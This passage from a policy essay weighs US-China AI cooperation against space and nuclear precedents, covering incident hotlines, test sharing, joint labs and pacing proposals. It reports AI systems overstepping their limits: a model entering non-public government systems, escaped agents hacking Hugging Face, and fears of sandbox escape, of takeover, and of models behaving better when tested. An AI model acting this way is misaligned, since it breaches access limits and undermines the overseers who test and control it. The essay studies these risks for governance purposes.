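Partners could still depend on each other for things they don't copy, such as medical records or specialised machines that stay in their home country. But the history of chips suggests that governments accept such dependence when they lack an alternative, and pay to develop one. Angela Li, who chairs the LSE China Development Forum, argued in CGTN's *Is DeepSeek America's 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) that the Cold War comparison is too simple because supply chains are interdependent. Chinese AI companies did depend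 on American chips, but Washington used that dependence against China. According to Graylin, China then passed up Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chipmakers. In space, the United States similarly paid SpaceX to end American reliance on Soyuz.

### Hidden work, shared danger and unequal partners

Nobody could hide a Moon rocket launch. A data centre is also hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. Even public releases are hard to interpret. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* concludes that DeepSeek's models caused alarm without marking a turning point. Still, space was less open than it looks in hindsight, since the Soviets kept their future plans secret even from their American partners. The Soviets and Americans managed to cooperate because a docking needs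 little separate verification, as both crews would know if the seal leaked.

AI could endanger far more people than a failed docking, but the larger danger does not automatically create a stronger motive to cooperate. NASA needed to know why the Soyuz 11 crew had died because its own astronauts would soon board a Soyuz. Yang notes that American firms, including Airbnb, use Chinese models. Those firms are in a similar position and have a practical reason to ask how the models fail.

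Agreeing on what counts as a failure may be harder in AI than in space. Kaneti, in *Imagining Cooperation*, treats the US-Soviet space programme as a lesson in the limits of cooperation and attributes those limits partly to incompatible ideas of common sense. Astronauts and cosmonauts at least agreed that a capsule had to be airtight. The meaning of "safety" is less clear in AI, since Chinese regulators check models for political messages as well as dangerous abilities.

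Inequality between the two countries matters less than either side's advocates suggest. The economist Michael Spence told China Daily that there was "almost no measurable difference" between American and Chinese models. This claim fits some tests better than others. An article in Lawfare argues that if the two countries are level, they should race less. But a country can be much weaker overall, as Russia was when it joined the ISS, and still be a useful partner if it has something the other lacks. China's experience of regulating AI and American safety research might both qualify.

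### The docking ring and its AI equivalent

All this supports a serious objection to Roach. The ISS is a single project with a planned end, whereas AI is becoming part of factories, armies and most office work. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) favour cooperation, but in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* they also describe AI as a foundational technology with major economic and military implications. An engineer who learned something in a joint AI laboratory could use it almost anywhere.

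However, the objection compares one space project with the whole of AI. Rockets were also military technology, as Khrushchev told Kennedy, and engineers later avoided the problem by agreeing only on the parts of the docking mechanism that touched. The fair comparison is therefore between the docking ring and an equally narrow part of AI.

A docking ring was safe to share because its dimensions did not help anyone build a missile and each country could keep the machinery behind it secret. Engineers could also test it on the ground. Several proposals for AI have some of these qualities.

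Shared labels for AI-generated content come close to fitting the comparison with space. Xiao suggests making the two countries' watermarks compatible, so that software in one could recognise a fake made in the other. This would reveal nothing about how to build a better model, and anyone could test whether it worked. But criminals can remove labels, and fake videos are a smaller danger than a pathogen.

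Graylin's proposal concerns pathogens directly. He says Chinese and American companies make the machines that synthesise biological material, and the two countries could program those machines to refuse dangerous sequences. This would work whichever AI model designed the sequence, much as the ring worked with either spacecraft. But a plain list of dangerous sequences would help a terrorist, so the machines would have to check orders without revealing the list.

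The comparison with space is weaker for methods of testing models, because these methods can also help a rival improve its models. Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing where the details are too risky to share. This would be safer but would give engineers less to work with.

A common form for reporting AI incidents is probably the nearest equivalent to a docking standard. It would state which system failed, when the trouble began, whether the system was still running and what traces it left on other people's computers. The two governments would need to agree on terms, which the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary described by China Focus would help with, but neither would need to reveal how its models worked. However, a government could fill in the form falsely, which is a weakness a docking ring does not have.

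AI cooperation also lacks the technical organisation that supported space cooperation. Engineers formed working groups on docking before they had a mission, but Yang wrote in September 2026 that the new incident channel amounted to an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, without a standing technical body.

### Three lessons that people merge

Space cooperation bears on whether rivals can cooperate at all, whether their leaders must agree first, and whether the work can survive a later crisis. Advocates often cite it as if there were one lesson to draw from it, but the evidence is different for each question.

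The space record shows that rivals can cooperate, and this conclusion carries over to AI because one example is enough to establish it. But the example is little evidence of how likely rivals are to cooperate. The United States and China have had the Apollo-Soyuz precedent for as long as they have both flown astronauts, and they have mostly chosen not to follow it.

Large space projects such as Apollo-Soyuz and the ISS needed political agreement first, but smaller work, such as the first docking talks and the biology flight of 1983, went ahead without it. AI followed the same pattern in 2025, when American and Chinese researchers kept meeting even though their governments did not.

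The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the Soviet Union and the United States helped to found near Vienna in 1972, may be a better guide to such research than the ISS. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a joint AI safety institute modelled on it. The original institute dealt only with research that was not secret, so spying never became a major problem. Governments still had to set it up, after years of talks. When the Reagan administration withdrew its support in 1982, a private American academy took over the US membership. The same approach would suit AI safety work that scientists already publish, but not tests that use secret information about weapons.

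Joint work sometimes survives a crisis. Cooperation on the ISS continued after Russia's actions in Crimea and Ukraine, but political disputes stopped two earlier attempts to follow Apollo-Soyuz with another crewed mission. Space cooperation survived when leaving would have crippled something valuable, as with the ISS, or when the work was too small to attract attention, as with the biology satellites.

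This lesson carries over to AI only under similar conditions. Either side could suspend an incident channel and lose little, so nothing about its design will protect it in a crisis over Taiwan, when it would be most useful. Technical exchanges could survive by staying small. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a joint laboratory, which would be far too prominent to survive that way. The two countries would have to depend on each other to keep it running, which is difficult to arrange with software.

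### Space or nuclear weapons?

Nuclear arms control is the main alternative to space as a precedent for AI. It has a system for checking that countries keep their promises, which space cooperation never had. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the strongest precedents because it combines binding commitments with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium because these are scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI because, unlike models, they are hard to copy.

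The treaty has drawbacks as a model. It recognises five nuclear powers and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons, and developing countries fear the same kind of inequality in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports that critics often cite the agency's trouble with enforcement. Where formal checks look impossible, some scholars turn to the looser parts of nuclear diplomacy, such as norms, openness about one's own practices and contact between experts. Sheehan's approach to AI safety is closer to these than to the treaty.

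Nuclear history also includes joint technical work. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, cites American and Soviet scientists who cooperated on reactor safety and on securing nuclear material. This is a useful precedent for sharing safety knowledge, but not all of it dates from the Cold War, as he suggests. The two countries agreed to work on reactor safety in 1988, two years after Chernobyl. American and Russian laboratories began their joint programme to secure nuclear material only in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union was gone and Russian institutes needed money, so the programme is weaker evidence of what active rivals will do.

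Nuclear history better explains why enemies set up hotlines and accept limits, because both involve a disaster neither side wants and promises each side must be able to check. Brundage and Werner also find it useful for AI as a whole, since nuclear technology produced both power stations and bombs. Space history better explains how rivals can make something together without showing each other everything, and why some joint projects continue after the good relations that produced them end. The nuclear comparison is more useful for the decisions facing Washington and Beijing in late 2026, which mostly concern warnings and limits. The space comparison becomes more relevant if they decide to build something together.

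Neither precedent deals well with private companies or with models that anyone can download. Yang points out that only a few states have nuclear weapons, which they keep in known places under military command. Most AI has spread far beyond such control, so Yang would rather treat its risks like a disease and build an early-warning system. Disease control relies on reports from many hospitals and laboratories, and companies are similarly likely to be the first to notice AI incidents. But disease control also has a bad precedent, because Chinese officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak until April 2003, months after doctors in Guangdong had begun treating patients.

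## What can the two governments do while they compete?

Washington and Beijing can warn each other when an AI system goes wrong, compare how they test models, and make the most dangerous models harder for terrorists to get. These steps don't require much trust, and neither country has to slow its AI development to take them. Each gains something even if the other does less than it promised.

### The 1963 hotline and its Chinese successors

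During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to hand urgent telegrams to a messenger, and he recalled that the embassy could only pray the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (quoted in Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In December 1962 the United States wrote a working paper on how accident, miscalculation or a failure of communication could start a war. That paper led to the hotline agreement of June 1963 (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*).

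The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each side typed in its own language, which left time for careful translation. Each government supplied the other, through its embassy, with tapes of random characters for encrypting messages. The machines used each stretch of tape only once, so a message that decrypted into readable text almost certainly came from someone who held the matching tape. Operators sent test messages every hour to check the line.

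In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help the ship. Soviet officers who saw the aircraft on radar might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A warning about a malfunctioning AI system would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side drew its own conclusions.

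The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. According to Ruhl, American officers successfully used the defence line in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared a surprise attack. But Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, reports that China did not answer calls on the leaders' line after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that the Chinese military also did not connect a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on the defence line in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

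Better equipment would not have solved this. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Karson and Koh report that a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice, so the line is slow even when both sides want to use it. The two countries' warnings about satellite collisions have a better record. They pass between technical offices and rarely embarrass anyone, which suggests that the incident channel should work similarly and carry routine messages as well as urgent ones.

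### What counts as an incident

The governments have not defined an incident. Karson and Koh propose defining it as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and endangers life or property so seriously that it requires "an urgent large-scale response". The channel would cover accidents, theft of models by third parties, and misuse by non-state groups, but not attacks that one government clearly ordered or slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's quality.

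This definition would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but it would also exclude some events that could cause a crisis. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident didn't require a large-scale response, but if the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily have suspected espionage. The two governments could add a second criterion covering any unauthorised entry by one country's AI into the other's government networks or critical infrastructure, however little damage it did.

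A government cannot use a warning channel to report an AI error that it has not noticed. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes such a case, based on CNN's reporting. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. While the Americans still believed the report, they could not have warned China that it was faulty. If they had boarded the ship and found nothing, they could have used the channel to explain the mistake. To prevent the boarding, someone in Washington had to check the report first.

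### Who sends a warning, and how the other side knows it is real

To give a useful warning about an AI fault, a government needs people who understand the fault and people with the authority to tell a rival about it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a single body with both the skill to test models and authority over national security. Karson and Koh would therefore pair two agencies on each side. In Washington, the State Department would lead because it already runs the American side of a similar centre for nuclear notices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, would provide the technical knowledge. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI.

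AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University prefers a dedicated military hotline. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, the other country could mistake that response for an attack, and the exchange could escalate faster than people can follow. The armed forces would have to be involved in such a case. But Karson and Koh are probably right to make civilians the main hosts, since China tends to suspend military contacts first when relations worsen. The civilian duty officers could pass a warning to their own armed forces within minutes. Bessent and He Lifeng would still matter because they can reach the two presidents, but neither can monitor a hotline around the clock or explain what a piece of code is doing.

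Companies will often notice an incident before any government does, so each country also needs a rule requiring its companies to report incidents to its government. Karson and Koh concede that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped. They would set up the channel anyway, because waiting for better systems could take too long.

The receiving officer has to know that a warning is genuine. A criminal, or a third country that wanted a crisis, could forge one, and AI can now imitate a minister's voice. The usual solution is a digital signature, which the sender creates with a secret key and the receiver checks with a matching public key. For more security, the two governments could also copy the method of 1963. Officials would exchange lists of secret codes in person, use each code once, and tie it to the content of the message so that nobody could alter the message on the way. The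 governments would need to test the system regularly and keep a second route, since an AI attack might well damage the network that carries the warning. Even an authenticated warning could be a lie, because authentication proves only who sent it.

### What follows an alert

The reply should not depend on a decision by top leaders. If they approved the wording of a simple receipt in advance, a duty officer could send it within minutes. The technical teams would then exchange updates until both considered the incident closed. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, add a joint review afterwards. They model their proposal on the two countries' existing talks about military encounters at sea, where a narrow subject and regular meetings have helped keep contact going.

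The 1963 agreement created a hotline but didn't require either side to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident with a nuclear weapon that could risk war. Ruhl would like a similar agreement for AI, possibly with notice of major training runs as well. Karson and Koh would keep warnings voluntary, which is easier to agree on and means neither side can accuse the other of breaking a promise. A voluntary channel is a sensible start, though a duty to warn would give a nervous official a better reason to report bad news.

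A government has several reasons not to warn its rival about an accident. It would have to admit a failure, might reveal how it detects intrusions, and could prompt the rival to impose sanctions on the company involved. It may also hope to fix the problem before anyone notices. Suppose that admitting an accident does a government C points of harm, and that the harm is D points if its rival discovers the accident and mistakes it for an attack. If q is the probability of discovery, the government does better to warn when q × D is greater than C. With invented values of 20 for D and 5 for C, it should warn only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If both governments promised to keep warnings secret and not to punish the sender, C might fall to 2, which would lower the threshold to 10%.

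### An attack on banks in both countries

A hypothetical case shows how the parts would work together. At 9.10 on a Tuesday morning in Shanghai, payments at a large bank begin to fail. Twenty minutes later, the same thing happens at a bank in New York, where it is Monday evening. Investigators suspect an AI agent because the attacking software changes its method within seconds whenever the banks block it. The Chinese team finds that the software's instructions come from a cloud account at an American company. The American team recovers part of the program and finds that it uses an openly released Chinese model. Each government now has evidence that seems to implicate the other.

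At 10.00 Shanghai time, the American duty officer sends a first notice. It gives the time of the attack, the addresses it came from and the digital fingerprints of the recovered files, which are short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents. It also states that the attack is still spreading and that the sender knows of no American agency behind it. It leaves out the bank's name and the methods the Americans used to find the files.

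The Chinese duty officer returns the standard receipt by 10.10. Half an hour later the Chinese team confirms that the fingerprints match files found in Shanghai, and sends the details of the American cloud account. The cloud company discovers that someone opened the account with stolen documents and suspends it at 11.05. Most attacks in both countries stop. A few copies of the agent keep running on rented servers in a third country, and Washington and Beijing ask that country to shut them down. Each government tells its armed forces that the cause is still under investigation and that the other country's banks are also victims.

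Neither side had to believe the other's denial. The attacks stopped, so the Americans could see that the account details were useful, and the Chinese could compare the fingerprints with their own files. This would give both governments a reason to keep investigating before they retaliated, though it would not prove that both were innocent, since one of them could have hired the criminals. If Chinese officials had waited several days for instructions, as Freeman expects them to, the Americans would have spent those days knowing only that a Chinese model had attacked a bank in New York.

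### A hidden weakness in cryptography

A second invented case is harder to classify. Suppose an American company, while testing an unreleased model, found a mathematical weakness in cryptography that banks and governments around the world rely on. The company told the US government and kept its method secret.

This would probably not qualify under Karson and Koh's definition, because the model would not have malfunctioned or escaped, nobody would have misused it, and the weakness would not yet have endangered life or property. Bessent's looser phrase, a serious incident involving a country's own models, could include it, because other countries might have to replace much of their software. The two governments would need to decide whether their definition covers such cases.

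Washington would also have a strong reason to keep quiet. A government that knows of a hidden weakness can fix its own systems first and may be able to read its rival's messages in the meantime. But while the weakness stays secret, criminals could use it to steal from banks in both countries. The two governments would do better to handle such discoveries separately from emergencies, under an agreed procedure for telling each other once a repair is available. The incident channel should not depend entirely on algorithms in which someone might find such a weakness, which is another argument for codes that officials exchange in person.

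### Comparing ways of testing models

Testers check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen, and whether it will stay under its operators' control. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan named two problems that American and Chinese experts could discuss (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). One is how to build a sandbox (a closed environment for running a model) that the model cannot escape. The other is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

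The test for the second problem is easy to share. Researchers give a model the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare its behaviour. A large difference suggests that earlier test results were too reassuring. A Chinese laboratory that learned this method would discover faults it had missed, but it would learn nothing about how OpenAI trains a model.

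Biological tests are riskier to share. To measure whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, researchers can compare people who have the model with people who don't. They can explain that method without revealing the laboratory steps in the test, which could help a terrorist. A long list of hard tasks with a way to mark the answers can also be used to train a model, so sharing a test of hacking skill can make a rival's model better at hacking.

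| What the two sides might share | What it would help them do | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of risk | Look for the same dangers | Almost nothing |
| Test designs, including sandboxes | Find hidden faults and prevent escapes | Little, unless a design has a weakness that attackers could use |
| Results in summary | Learn which risks the other side takes seriously | Roughly what its best models can do |
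| Full test questions | Compare results exactly | Dangerous knowledge, and material for training |
| Access to unreleased models | Check the results directly | Answers that a rival could use to copy the model |

The first two rows are the best place to start. For results, the two governments could avoid most of the secrecy problem by testing the same openly released model, since both can download it. If the American team found that the model gave useful help with a cyberattack and the Chinese team did not, they could compare methods to find out why, without discussing either country's secret models. Comparing methods would also help check competence, because a team that invented its results would struggle to explain them.

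### Locks for a rival's weapons

Knight and Singer cite Cold War technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This technology includes the coded locks that American engineers developed in the early 1960s. Nobody could arm a locked weapon without the right code, so an officer who seized a bomb could not easily use it. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks publicly in December 1962, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar.

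A lock makes an unauthorised launch less likely without making a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate, so the United States could gain from Soviet locks even if the Soviet Union remained hostile. Sharing the principle was also safer than sharing the exact design, which might have helped someone defeat the American locks.

However, a safety method can strengthen a rival without making its models more capable. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may be willing to send them to more bases and keep them readier for use. Similarly, a company that can control a model better can sell it more widely or give it more freedom to act. Sheehan's test of whether a method adds much more safety than capability is still useful, but officials should also ask what the method would allow the other country to do next.

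### Safety in parallel

In Sheehan's plan for "AI safety in parallel", published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, such exchanges help each government make its own domestic decisions, and a binding agreement is welcome but not necessary. An American team might explain how it tests whether a model evades human control. Chinese regulators could then add a similar test to their rules if they found it useful, without promising Washington anything. The government talks would cover sensitive subjects, leaving the rest to the unofficial ones.

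Sheehan insists that the talks must not become a bargain in which China offers more safety in return for chips. A government that takes precautions only as a concession is likely to implement them badly, so Sheehan would have the Americans walk away if Chinese officials wanted only to make that trade. Refusing to bargain would protect the export controls, but it may be hard in practice because the AI dialogue is part of a trade negotiation.

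The aims that Reuters reported from Bessent's November speech, such as comparing tests and keeping human judgment in command, fit this approach quite well. Xinhua reported that human control was also one of Xi's aims in Shenzhen. Jiang warns that both governments could use the same phrase to justify different amounts of freedom for machines, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Even without a shared definition, the parallel approach would at least require each government to explain what an operator can see, how long the operator has to decide, and whether the operator can stop the system.

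Others at the Brookings event were similarly cautious. Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which officials start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

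An exchange can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that both governments may want to talk mainly to look responsible. The simplest way to judge the parallel approach is therefore to check whether either country has changed its own tests, rules or laboratory practices after a year of meetings. If neither has, the meetings will have done little for safety.

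### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals

Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for an official dialogue for feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six took part in unofficial talks on AI safety. The risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons scored near the top overall, along with controls on biological uses of models and threats from non-state groups. The former officials were more pessimistic and gave better than even odds to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The sample was small and came from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, but the results suggest that experience of negotiating with China makes people more pessimistic.

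The measures depend on whether companies keep a model on their own servers. If they do, the two governments could agree on minimum customer checks and share information about patterns of misuse, much as Chan suggests. They would not need to hand over customers' names, so the exchange would protect privacy and avoid helping either country's police find dissidents.

A secret model must also be protected from theft, because a thief who copies its weights can run it without the company's controls. The governments could compare methods of guarding weights, which would benefit both unless one hoped to steal the other's weights. They could also use the incident channel to report a theft by a criminal group. An early warning would give banks and hospitals in both countries time to prepare.

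Openly released models are much harder to control because nobody can recall the copies, so a rule that applied only after release would come too late. Before releasing a model openly, developers can leave dangerous biological or hacking material out of its training data, test it after trying to strip its safeguards, and offer it only through their own servers for a few months. None of these steps would permanently stop a skilled group, which could retrain the model or combine it with other tools.

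Such rules would burden China more than the United States, because Chinese companies depend on open releases to win users abroad. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it turned to a Chinese one after an attack. A ban on all open releases would therefore do a lot of harm for an uncertain gain. It would be more reasonable for both countries to delay a model's release only when tests show that it adds substantially to what an attacker can already do. They could agree on the tests and still decide separately about each model.

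If open models remain about half a year behind the leading models in hacking, as Barry estimates, a dangerous ability will take roughly that long to spread to anyone with enough computing power. Defenders can use that time to find and repair weaknesses with the stronger models. American and Chinese companies rely on much of the same open-source software, so a repair in one country often protects the other. This also explains why the former officials in Kimmel's survey thought the topic feasible. Engineers can publish a repair for everyone, and neither government has to trust the other's description of it. The two governments would still need to agree on when to publish, because attackers can learn from a repair where the weakness was.

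### What the unofficial talks have produced

Experts have discussed many of these measures for years in Track 2 meetings. Two private foundations have funded the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which has brought together delegations of nearly 40 people, according to China Focus. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust. Brookings and Tsinghua published their glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions side by side, so officials can see where the two countries use a word differently before they put it in an agreement.

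Members of both delegations have also written papers on military AI. Sisson is the American contributor to one set, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In September 2026, Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang's hotline proposal appeared at the same time. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

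The International Dialogues on AI Safety focus more on technical risks. Starting in October 2023, they held five meetings, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines, including ones against AI systems that copy themselves without permission and AI that helps develop weapons. Before the May 2026 summit, two former American officials made a smaller effort, holding meetings in Shanghai and Beijing on the loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe their work there as testing frameworks and building relationships.

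The evidence that all this changed government policy is suggestive at best. The strongest claim is that five years of Track 2 discussions laid the groundwork for the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, as Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues. The subject and timing of the talks fit this claim, and some participants advise their governments. But Brookings helped to run the talks. Washington had also made the same pledge with Britain and France in 2022, so the presidents might have reached their agreement without the talks.

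The incident channel raises the same problem. Ruhl proposed one in 2024, Karson and Koh proposed one after the May 2026 summit, and Jiang published a proposal about two weeks before the presidents agreed to create the channel. Officials may have read some of this work, but they could also have reached the idea on their own, since hotlines are a familiar response to the fear of accidental war and several AI models had just broken into other organisations' systems.

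The two governments could strengthen the connection between Track 2 and official talks. China Focus suggests that Track 2 participants work directly with standards bodies in both countries, and Camp and Bachman want more scientists in the talks, including staff from American national laboratories. Carnegie Endowment would also include companies' technical experts, provided officials remember that the companies have their own interests. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask for public comments before the next official round, as it did for the Board of Trade. If the governments later published a definition of an AI incident that borrowed from the experts' drafts, that would be much better evidence of the experts' influence than the order in which the proposals appeared.

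## Could they build AI together or agree to slow it?

Two proposals would require much more from Washington and Beijing than a hotline does. One would merge leading American and Chinese AI companies into a single laboratory. The other, called pacing, would deliberately slow or time the development of more capable AI. The United States could lose its lead under either proposal, and neither government has taken them up.

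### The case for a joint laboratory

The philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib proposed the laboratory in April 2025. They think coming second in the AI race could be fatal, because the winner might gain a military advantage that nobody could resist. A country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack before its rival finished. If both countries obtained the same powerful system at the same time, the balance of power would stay the same and neither would have that reason to attack.

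Goldstein and Salib don't think disarmament would work. A government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but giving up frontier AI would also mean losing the medicines and economic growth it might bring. Unlike missiles, though, AI models can be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country could end the race at any time by giving its model to the other. But nobody would believe a promise to do so, because a country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

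A joint laboratory is meant to solve this by being the best in the world, so that each government would know nobody else could build a better model than the one it had. To achieve this, Goldstein and Salib would merge two top companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it until it had the world's largest stock of chips. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models about equally, since a country that could run only a few copies would gain little from having the same model.

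The plan relies on the laboratory's size to prevent cheating, since a secret national project would have to beat a rival with more chips and better researchers. But a cheater could start with the joint model and secretly improve it. The laboratory would probably reduce a cheater's lead from years to months. That would be a real gain, but a few months could be decisive if AI systems were designing their own successors. The equal split of computing power would also require each country to count the other's chips, so the laboratory would still face the problem of verification.

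### Secrets, staff, owners and armies

OpenSeek would expose the technology its researchers work on, whereas a docking ring let space engineers cooperate while hiding the machinery behind it. Goldstein and Salib see leaks between OpenSeek's American and Chinese researchers as a benefit, because they think both countries need to advance together. That would suit a government that wants parity, but Trump wants to keep the American lead, which Washington's chip controls are meant to preserve.

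The laboratory would also struggle to employ people under current American policy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explained that the US can require a licence before a foreigner in the country receives export-controlled items. The order therefore probably stopped some Anthropic employees from using models they worked on. About half of OpenSeek's staff might face the same restriction.

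Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the governments would persuade private companies to merge. Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American team at the Geneva talks in 2024 and later joined the company, told a Senate committee that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in restricted places such as China (Chhabra, 2025). Companies outside the merger would also keep competing with OpenSeek. American investors already put so much money into AI that the two governments would have to either spend enormous sums to stay ahead or restrain their own firms.

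Military use is a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations relayed reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A joint laboratory would give both countries' armed forces the same model for such operations. Goldstein and Salib accept this because they want a balance of power, not disarmament. But the laboratory's engineers would also know the model's weaknesses. An engineer from either country who had learned how to mislead it could help their own armed forces attack the other country's systems built on it.

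These obstacles make a joint laboratory to develop frontier AI very unlikely while the two governments see each other as military rivals. They matter much less for a joint laboratory that studies AI safety and publishes its results.

### The institute near Vienna

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, an East-West research centre, shows what such a laboratory could look like. In 1966 President Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore the idea with Moscow. Bundy's main Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official. The talks took six years, and in October 1972 scientific organisations from 12 countries signed the institute's charter in London. The members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments, which helped East and West Germany both join before they had recognised each other.

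An American, Howard Raiffa, became the first director, and Gvishiani chaired the council. Researchers from both blocs worked on problems such as energy, water and pollution in a former palace in Laxenburg, Austria. In the 1980s they built a computer model of acid rain that calculated how sulphur from one country's chimneys fell on its neighbours. European governments used the model when they negotiated a 1994 treaty on sulphur emissions. Because every government could examine the calculations, none had to rely on a rival's figures.

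An AI institute could do similar work, such as developing tests that both governments trust or studying how a malfunctioning agent spreads between networks. The original institute is therefore a good precedent for joint safety research, but it is a poor one for OpenSeek because it did not build anything its members were racing to own.

### The 1979 science agreement

The United States and China already have a framework for joint research, the Science and Technology Agreement, which Roach would build on. They signed it on 31 January 1979, a month after establishing diplomatic relations. It sets common terms, such as who owns the results, and lets government agencies arrange projects under it, but it does not pay for research or require any. In one of the best-known projects, American and Chinese health researchers gave folic acid to Chinese women in the 1990s and showed that it prevented serious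 birth defects. Both countries needed that result, and American mothers benefited from a trial that would have been hard to run in the United States.

The governments used to renew the agreement about every five years. When it came up for renewal in 2023, members of Congress objected that it helped China's military, and the Biden administration extended it for only six months at a time. It lapsed in August 2024. That December, the two sides signed a new version, which covers basic research between government agencies and adds rules on researchers' safety and on sharing data.

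The new version leaves out AI but does not forbid cooperation on it. An AI institute would need its own agreement, including terms on ownership and publication. NASA and the White House science office could not easily take part on the American side, because the Wolf Amendment restricts both. Universities could still work together, but without the agreement's protection.

### The calls for pacing

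Proposals to pause or slow AI go back to at least 2023, but they gained momentum after OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI paused training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

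At the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which argued that no company or country can slow AI progress alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not ask for a pause. According to Fortune (2026), it said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. This was a modest request, since a government could fund the tools without deciding to use them. Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on slowing down together.

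Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal in ways nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable group could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

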